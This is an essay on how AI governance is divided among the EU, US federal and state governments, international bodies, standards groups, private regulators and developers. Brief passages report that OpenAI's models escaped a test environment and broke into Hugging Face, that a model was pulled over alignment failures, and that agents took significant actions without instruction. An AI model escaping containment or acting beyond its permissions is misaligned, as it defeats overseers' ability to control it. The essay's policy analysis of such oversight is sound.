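The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, illustrates his point. In *Recital 176*, reproduced by the European Commission, the legislators list the Act's aims, starting with a better-functioning internal market, and declare, in the language of Article 5, that member states cannot sufficiently achieve them. The Commission had argued this at greater length, but in support of its own proposal for the Act.

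A court is a more neutral judge, but courts are reluctant to overrule legislators on this kind of question. In the thirty years after the subsidiarity principle entered the treaties in 1993, the EU's Court of Justice never annulled a law for breaching it. Judges would find the question even harder for frontier AI, because much of the evidence on whether a national regulator can cope is about what the models can do, and the developers and a few testers hold most of that evidence.

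### When does a common rule cost less than separate ones?

Economists replaced the vague word "sufficiently" with a comparison of costs. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates showed that people are at least as well off when each local government provides the level of a public service that suits its own residents as when a central government provides one level everywhere. This is his decentralisation theorem. It rests on four assumptions, and AI puts each of them in doubt:

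- The service affects only the people of the jurisdiction that provides it. A model released in one country can harm people in another.
- It costs the same whichever level provides it. Testing a frontier model, like laboratory work for the police, is cheaper to do once than in fifty places.
- The central government can offer only a uniform level. A real one can sometimes vary its rules by region or sector.
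- Local governments choose what is best for their residents. A government may instead favour a large local employer.

A small example shows how the comparison works. Two jurisdictions of equal size regulate the same AI product on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. People in one prefer a strictness of 2 and people in the other prefer 8. Each jurisdiction's loss is the squared distance between the rule it lives under and the rule it prefers, so large mismatches count for much more than small ones. If both must live under a rule *r*, their total loss is:

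(*r* − 2)² + (*r* − 8)²

The best uniform rule is the midpoint, 5, which gives each jurisdiction a loss of 9, for a total of 18. Separate rules of 2 and 8 produce no loss, as the theorem implies.

Now suppose that one jurisdiction's choice also affects people outside it, which is called a spillover, and that only the uniform rule removes this effect. Separate rules then produce a loss equal to the harm from the spillover, while the uniform rule still produces a loss of 18. The uniform rule is better once the harm exceeds 18. Jurisdictions that want similar things lose less under a common rule, so if the jurisdictions in this example preferred 4 and 6, the uniform rule would be better once the harm exceeded 2.

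The case for a uniform rule also depends on which rule is chosen. If one jurisdiction controls the centre and imposes its own preference on both, the loss is 36, and the spillover must do twice as much harm to justify that rule.

A minimum standard can cause a smaller loss than either arrangement. Suppose the spillover comes only from weak rules and disappears once every rule is at least 5. If the centre sets a minimum of 5, the lenient jurisdiction moves up to 5 and loses 9, while the strict one stays at 8 and loses nothing. The total loss is half that under the uniform rule. The uniform rule is better only if the remaining difference between 5 and 8 causes a further loss of more than 9, perhaps because companies must build two versions of their product.

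Governments can use experience to estimate the spillover from ordinary products, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a model that might cause irreversible harm. Because the choice of level depends on that estimate, two people who want equally strict rules may still disagree about which level of government should decide.

### A rough division of AI decisions

The table uses the same comparison to provisionally assign five kinds of decision to levels of government. These assignments are based on judgements about where the spillover stops, and current law often differs from them.

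| Decision | Spillover | Lowest adequate level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a school uses an AI tutor | Small, since its own pupils and teachers feel most of the effect | The school or local authority, within national rules on children and data |
| Whether a company may sell an AI medical device | Moderate, since patients bear the harm locally but makers sell across borders | A national regulator, or a regional one for a shared market |
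| Who pays when an AI system causes harm | Moderate, since weak rules in the developer's home may leave victims elsewhere without compensation | State or national courts, with agreed rules for cross-border cases |
| Whether a developer may release a frontier model | Large, since people in many countries can use it, or copy it if it is an open-weight model | For a closed model, the developer's home government, if it counts harm abroad; for an open-weight model, a common international minimum |
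| Whether a very large training run may go ahead | Potentially worldwide, even if nobody releases the model | A common minimum among all states able to host such runs |

Decisions about training runs belong at such a high level because harm can begin before a model is released. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. A rule that applied only when a company launched a product in Europe would have taken effect too late.

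The condition for closed models is also hard to meet. A home government can order a developer to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but most of the people the model could harm can't vote in that government's elections. For training runs and open-weight releases, no institution at the lowest adequate level has authority over everyone concerned, although several proposals would create one.

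One product can also involve several levels of government, so it is often more useful to ask how to divide a decision than which level should make all of it. A European school can choose whether to buy a tutoring program, while EU legislators set the safety requirements its maker must meet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives December 2027 as the start date for the requirements on high-risk uses in education and August 2028 for those on medical devices.

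### How the European Union divides the work

The AI Act assigns enforcement for AI models and for most products that use them to different authorities. Under Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run today's chatbots. It works through its AI Office. Legislators centralized this enforcement to make the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as hiring software.

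The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It may also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though the AI Office may first try to settle the matter through talks (SpringLex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models the Act treats as posing systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

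The EU also moved some supervision from national authorities to its AI Office that summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI if it sells a tutoring program that runs on its own model, but Finnish authorities supervise an unrelated Finnish company that builds a similar program on OpenAI's model.

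Legislators left several fields with national authorities, even where one company makes both the model and the product. These include medical devices and other products with their own safety laws, critical infrastructure, and certain systems that police, border authorities, banks or courts use. National supervisors already know the organisations involved, while a central office would have to learn the work from the beginning. The case for central supervision is strongest for the underlying model, because 27 authorities would otherwise examine the same one.

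The two levels have to deal with each other under the Omnibus:

- If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach in the AI Office's area, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and explain a refusal.
- Before the Office bans a system from a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market.
- If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is legal.

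These duties come close to the mutual adjustment in the definition of polycentricity. In *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, Decker regards the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, as a polycentric system. He argues that such bodies could broaden participation and make regulation more responsive. He bases this on a preliminary mapping of the organisations involved rather than on measured results.

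However, the EU has more authority than its member states in this division. According to the Act's opening recital, quoted by SpringLex, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. This is pre-emption, in which higher-level law displaces lower-level law on the same matter. In the terms of the example, the EU has often chosen a uniform rule where it could have set a floor.

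Neither level was well prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only 8 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, as 高 reports from a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The legislators gave slow national preparation as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) reports that Italy published the last law it needed for enforcement on 8 October 2026 and gave its National Cybersecurity Agency the power to inspect companies without notice.

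Under Article 5, the weakness of national authorities justifies moving their work to Brussels only if the Union would do it better. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It would need many more people to take on the national authorities' work as well.

In its newest ban, the EU on 2 December 2026 prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will both enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what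 they were doing about the spread of such apps.

### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has no comparable division of powers over AI. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law, and the states have acted in its place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports these figures and the industry's attempts to replace the states' rules with a national standard.

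The first of those attempts failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

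In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without authority from Congress. The courts have not settled the matter. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court ruled.

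The main bill in the House of Representatives is narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and noted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for people who use AI.

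By then, both sides mostly accepted a federal role and disagreed about what would be left to the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported a debate on 1 December between Butler, CCIA president Matt Schruers and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah.

Schruers argued for one standard that companies could follow in all fifty states. States may define AI products differently, and some of their requirements conflict, such as laws that require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect or keep. Small companies are least able to afford compliance and may leave some states. The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption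 of AI.

A better argument for a national rule than this figure is that a strict state law can also affect people in other states. If California has the strictest law and a developer designs a single nationwide product to comply with it, California legislators decide what people in Texas can use, even though Texans can't vote for them.

Fiefia replied that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states. He objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Similarly, the country's governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern the use of AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors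 Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Subsidiarity supports much of that division. The developers covered by the FRONTIER Act make the models with the largest spillovers, so a federal rule for them is easier to justify than one for chatbots in schools. But this is a reason for a federal minimum, not for barring states from adding to it. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

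Trahan moved in that direction on 19 November with an outline of a revised bill. It would turn the pre-emption clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. In the worked example, such a change halves the loss from the common rule. But the example has only one scale of strictness, and real laws have several. A state law that makes companies verify every user's age may protect children better than the federal rule but protect privacy less. Somebody would still have to decide whether that law was "more protective", and Trahan had not yet published the full text of her bill.

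The November elections made a federal floor more likely. Democrats won the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). They still can't overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto on their own.

### What a federation has and the world lacks

Both systems have a way to end these disputes. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and state judges must apply it. Butler's objection to the executive order relies on the same rule, because he argues that an order cannot override state law without a federal law behind it. If the two sides still disagree, the Supreme Court can decide.

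The EU has a weaker supremacy rule. The Court of Justice has held since 1964 that EU law prevails over national law, and it reviews the AI Office's decisions, including its fines. But in 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The Union survived this, which suggests that a supremacy rule can work even if some courts dispute its limits, provided they follow it nearly all the time.

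States have only fragments of such a system. Under the UN Charter, a country's obligations to the United Nations prevail over its other treaties, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto the Council's binding decisions. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority. Even an established international tribunal can fail if a powerful member stops cooperating. The World Trade Organization's appeals body became unable to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

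The June order on Fable 5 shows how American and European law could conflict over AI, because its ban on foreign nationals would have covered most of the AI Office's staff. Washington lifted the order about a month before the Office gained the power to demand access to models for evaluation. Had a similar order been in force in August, American law could have forbidden Anthropic to give the access that European law required. A federal court can settle a conflict between Washington and California, and the Court of Justice can settle one between the AI Office and Italy, but no court could have settled this one. If neither government had given way, Anthropic would have had to break one of the two laws or stop offering the model in Europe.

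## Which authorities govern AI now, and do they form a system?

No court could have settled a clash between the June order and the AI Office, but many bodies now have some lesser authority over AI. Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes, tracks more than 60 jurisdictions daily. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) leads its summary of the repository's findings for October 2026 with five AI developments. The European Commission consulted on its procedure for enforcing the AI Act, Italy named its national authorities, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls, Japan set up a council on AI and digital reform, and the EU and Canada issued a joint statement on AI safety. In every case except the joint statement, one authority acted alone.

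To judge control, it is more useful to sort the authorities by what they can do to a developer than to count their measures.

| Power | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | UN scientific panel, UN Global Dialogue | Nobody has to act on what they learn |
| Set standards | International and European standards bodies, US agencies, the World AI Cooperation Organization | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
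| Test | National AI institutes, the EU's AI Office, private evaluators | Most need the developer's permission |
| Forbid | National governments, the EU, developers themselves | Stops at the border, or at the company's own models |
| Punish | The EU, courts, attorneys general, sectoral regulators | Usually comes after the harm |

### What international bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss the subject. Its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

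By September 2026 the panel had issued its first thematic brief. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited outside experts, including staff of frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to take part in the panel's work, according to Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel needs their help because it can't require companies to disclose information.

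China has promoted a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims). At least seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). RCC, a body of communications administrations from post-Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. WAICO is far less powerful than its name suggests, since none of these functions involves licensing models or inspecting laboratories.

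The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding treaty on AI in 2024. States that ratify it must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's rules or take other measures towards the same ends. The treaty exempts national security and sets no limits specific to frontier models.

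Two political statements followed in autumn 2026. In September, 20 governments and the EU endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The statement doesn't create that institution or define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories.

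Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, this time including Britain and France, and nine companies that signed on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a public repository. They also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether this requires a new mechanism for cooperation. The United States and China are again absent from the list.

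These groups overlap more than rival blocs would. Kazakhstan, for instance, is a founding member of WAICO and also endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call. It can therefore take part in two discussions about standards, but it has no authority over the companies that build frontier models.

### Who writes the standards and who runs the tests?

Much of the detail in AI governance comes from standards bodies, where technical experts, many of them from industry, agree on common practices. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a voluntary standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A standard matters much more once a law refers to it, which first happened under the EU's AI Act on 14 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that that standard,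 EN 18286, covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. Using it is voluntary, but regulators presume that providers who apply it meet the Act's quality management requirements. Other providers have to show compliance another way.

Companies also write standards without any government. Lawfare reports that in December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced an Agentic AI Foundation. The new foundation, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare, develops shared tools and standards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Its conventions could shape how agents behave long before a legislature considers the matter, if most developers adopt them.

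Testing an AI model requires access to it. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of national AI safety institutes in 2024, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The signatories in Paris want the network to help make test results comparable and available to countries in other regions. A country that can't afford an institute could then use other countries' results, much as a small police department could use another department's laboratory.

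The network itself has no power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of its best-equipped members, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory right to demand access. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which has been able to require access since August. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has some reason to be tactful about what it publishes, and it may learn nothing if the developer refuses access.

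### Governments that can forbid, and regulators that can punish

The Commerce Department used an existing power for a new purpose when it applied its authority over exports to Fable 5, which led to the model's suspension. It uses the same authority over the chips that developers need for training, so it influences who can build a frontier model as well as who can use one. Few governments have that much leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a small number of countries.

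China has the most direct control over public release. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. The rules also require the service's output to uphold "core socialist values", so the review serves censorship as well as safety. The rules don't apply to research and development that isn't offered to the Chinese public, so they leave out much of what could go wrong in training.

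The Chinese government has kept adding to these rules. In May 2026 it issued opinions on the development of agents (Buza and Giardini 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), and in September it released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The framework's earlier editions offered guidance and carried no penalties of their own. Buza and Yönt Gökcen also list an Australian bill titled "AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control".

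Sectoral regulators already have staff, legal powers and enforcement experience, but they cover narrower subjects. In 2026 Canada's privacy authorities published findings from an investigation of OpenAI, and South Korea's competition regulator opened an inquiry into AI services. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August. This brought ChatGPT under the strictest duties of the EU's law on online platforms, in addition to the AI Act.

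Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how financial firms were preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities, and found that the models were exposing software weaknesses faster than many firms could respond (summarised by the law firm TLT, 2026). The authority can make a bank improve its defences, but it has no say in whether a developer releases a model that threatens the bank. Sectoral regulators are often in this position because they govern the users or victims of a danger that begins outside their sector.

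American states have sued AI developers under consumer law. Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026 alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas sued nine days later. Those claims were still undecided in late November. Florida went further in a child safety case and asked the court to restrict OpenAI's development of future models. If the court agreed, a case about children in one state could limit a product that people use worldwide.

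### What developers have promised

The company that builds a frontier model is usually the first to decide whether the model is safe enough. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that follow the same basic procedure. The developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, and tests for those capabilities as the model improves. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards before continuing development or releasing the model. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

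Companies sometimes hold a model back even when no public authority has ordered it. TLT reported that OpenAI pulled its next-generation model in September 2026 over alignment failures, meaning that the model didn't reliably behave as its developers intended.

But a company that writes its own rules can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under a revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. These clauses are a form of mutual adjustment, which is supposed to make polycentric governance work, but here it lets one careless developer weaken the promises of the others.

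California's frontier AI law gives developers' published frameworks some legal force. A large developer must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, and the state can fine it for false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But the developer still decides what the framework requires, so a company with a weak one can comply easily.

Developers made further promises in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, whereas evaluators who arrive shortly before launch would have missed July's escape from a test environment. How much control this provides depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether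 they can go to a regulator without the company's consent.

On 29 September President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which DCO's *Policy Tracker* describes as a voluntary, non-binding pact. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord can't be enforced in court, a company could violate it by dismissing a critical auditor without breaking the law.

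The companies in Paris promised, more specifically, to keep mechanisms for shutting down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate", to support independent evaluation. A French safety group, CeSIA, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That is fair as a description of its enforcement, but a shutdown mechanism would be useful even if a company installed it voluntarily.

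### Private regulators with a public licence

Some writers want to keep the technical skill of private bodies but give a government power over them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme works as follows:

1. A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and leaves the methods open.
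2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those results.
3. Each developer the scheme covers must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, inspects its clients and penalises those that break the rules.
5. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The developer gets rules from people who understand its technology, and can move to a better regulator if there is one. The government doesn't have to write technical rules that may be out of date within months.

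Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system of private regulators licensed by the government. A developer that meets a regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it broke the standards, and reckless or deceitful conduct would not be covered. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores violations.

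Two California bills drew on parts of this idea. The table compares the proposals with the bills as introduced in 2025.

| Proposal | Who approves the private body | What the private body does | What the developer gains | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government | Writes rules, inspects and penalises | A choice of regulator | The developer faces penalties, and the regulator can lose its licence |
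| Ball | A government commission | Sets standards, certifies and audits | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | The developer loses protection, and the regulator can lose its licence |
| SB 813 | The state attorney general | Certifies models and monitors compliance | A defence against claims for injury or property damage | The private body can withdraw certification, and the state can withdraw approval |
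| AB 1405 | A state agency, which enrols auditors | Audits AI systems under rules on independence | An audit from an enrolled auditor | The public can report an auditor's misconduct |

SB 813 was close to Ball's scheme, while AB 1405 was closer to ordinary regulation of accountants. Enrolling auditors makes it easier to trace who did a bad audit, but doesn't guarantee that auditors know what to look for.

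If certification under Ball's scheme blocks lawsuits by victims of a certified model, those victims bear more of the loss. Courts would also have fewer chances to bring out evidence that an auditor missed.

Competition between private regulators creates another difficulty, because developers have reason to prefer the cheapest and least demanding one. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing which regulators are too lenient. Elinor Ostrom's carbon market example is discouraging, because its certifiers approved projects after a few hours of work. A government can correct lenient regulators if it can measure their results, as it can for common harms such as fraud, but results are much harder to measure for catastrophes.

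Suppose a government will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a regulator's clients cause a catastrophe. A regulator that just meets this standard has about a 99 percent chance (0.999¹⁰) of going ten years without one. A regulator whose clients are ten times as dangerous still has about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely distinguish the two. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them.

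Congress may add to the demand for auditors. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggested monitoring separate AI institutions by asking whether their principles and rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to complement one another, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps.

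The rules conflict less often than one might expect, partly because many of them are voluntary. The clearest recent disagreement is about whether testing should be compulsory. On 21 September 2026, the governments behind the Finnish and Norwegian call asked for mandatory testing before release. Eight days later, the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, chose a voluntary accord. A company can satisfy both by getting its models tested, so the disagreement doesn't yet force anyone to break one rule to obey another.

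Coordination works best inside a country. Britain's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They issued a joint statement on protecting people and businesses as AI agents become more common, and wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents, setting out what they expect of firms that sell them (Society for Computers & Law, *This week's Tech-law round-up*). An agent that handles someone's money and messages could fall under all four regulators, and without this coordination a firm would have to work out alone how their demands fit together. Cooperation is much easier for these regulators than for states because all four answer to the same Parliament.

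The best example of gap-filling concerns incidents that happen before a model is released. In October, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin explains that they cover cases where an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. The White House's Super Intelligence Force separately called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. The agencies responded quickly to a real gap, but the practices are voluntary, so developers can ignore them.

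Many of these authorities take each other into account. The signatories in Paris built on the Seoul commitments and the September call, and wanted to use the existing network of institutes. Under McGinnis's distinction, such bodies are at least proto-polycentric, because they adjust to one another and keep producing new institutions. But the word "fragmented" in the title of Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* fits the places where nobody has tried to connect the bodies.

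The relationship between the United States and China is the hardest to classify. Under the Ostrom definition, centres can adjust to each other as competitors, as these two do, but their behaviour must also become coherent and predictable. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, while Congress considered a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Companies in either country could hardly have planned around these decisions.

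The authorities that govern AI form several partial systems. The EU has one with courts and common rules, Britain's regulators have a smaller one, and a loose group of governments, institutes and developers has begun to build another across borders. When Vincent Ostrom revised his theory of polycentricity, he added the condition that a general system of rules connect the authorities, and no such system connects all of these.

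### Decisions that no authority can take

Some of the most important decisions about frontier AI currently have no owner:

- **Stopping a kind of training everywhere.** A government can stop a run on its own territory if its law allows, and the United States can make chips harder to get. Nobody can order all developers to stop.
- **Recalling an open-weight model.** A court can order the publisher to take down its copy, but not find and delete everyone else's.
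- **Inspecting a foreign laboratory.** No international body can check whether a state or company is keeping a promise about training without the host government's consent.
- **Declaring an emergency with consequences for all.** The September call asked for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a threshold. At present no such threshold binds anyone, and nobody has the job of announcing that a developer has crossed it.
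- **Settling who pays for harm across borders.** The governments in Paris recognised that their laws should clarify this, but they created no court or fund to compensate victims.

Even the United States has improvised part of its AI governance. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Commerce Department had in effect halted one in June, but it did so using its power over exports. A statute written for this purpose could set the grounds for a halt and a way to appeal.

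A second weakness is that many existing rules bind only those who volunteer.

| Rule | Who accepts it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No legal penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies at signing | No legal penalty |
| A developer's safety framework | The developer that wrote it | A possible fine in California for misleading statements about it |
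| EN 18286 | Providers that choose it | Loss of the presumption that they comply with the matching EU requirements |
| US practices for AI incidents | Developers that choose them | No legal penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Scrutiny by the other states in the treaty |

Voluntary rules can influence companies, and some later become law. California now requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which some already did, and the EU gave legal weight to a standard that remains voluntary. Customers and insurers can also require compliance with a standard before they sign a contract.

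But the signatories differ from one voluntary agreement to the next. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Declaration, according to the Dutch government's list of the declaration's signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, while Microsoft and Mistral signed only the declaration. A developer that signs neither still has to follow the law where it operates or sells its products, including in Europe and China, where the law covers a great deal. But a developer that trains a powerful model for its own use in a country without such laws may not have to answer to any of the authorities described here.

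## Is a divided system more reliable than a single world body?

A world body with authority over every developer would leave nobody outside the rules. But if it approved a dangerous model by mistake, no other regulator could stop the release. Supporters of polycentric governance think a divided system is safer because several overseers can catch the same mistake, governments can learn from each other's rules, and willing countries can act before everyone agrees. These advantages depend on the centres being separate in practice. In 2026, the testing of frontier models turned out to be less separate than it had seemed.

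### The case for a network

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several of OpenAI's founders have called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) consider this premature. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and sends data by another route if one cable fails. They expect a "network of networks" to protect AI governance from failure at any single point in the same way.

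The best evidence offered by advocates of a divided system is how ideas have spread from the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. Japan proposed in 2016 that the group study AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took over the project, and 44 countries eventually adopted the principles it published in 2019. After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers within about a year. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD designed a system for companies to report how they apply it. Nobody had to wait for a worldwide agreement, because a few like-minded governments wrote a draft and others joined when they were ready.

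All of this was voluntary, however, and a country that ignored the OECD's principles did little harm to those that followed them. Kerry and colleagues accept that some matters are different, and write that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

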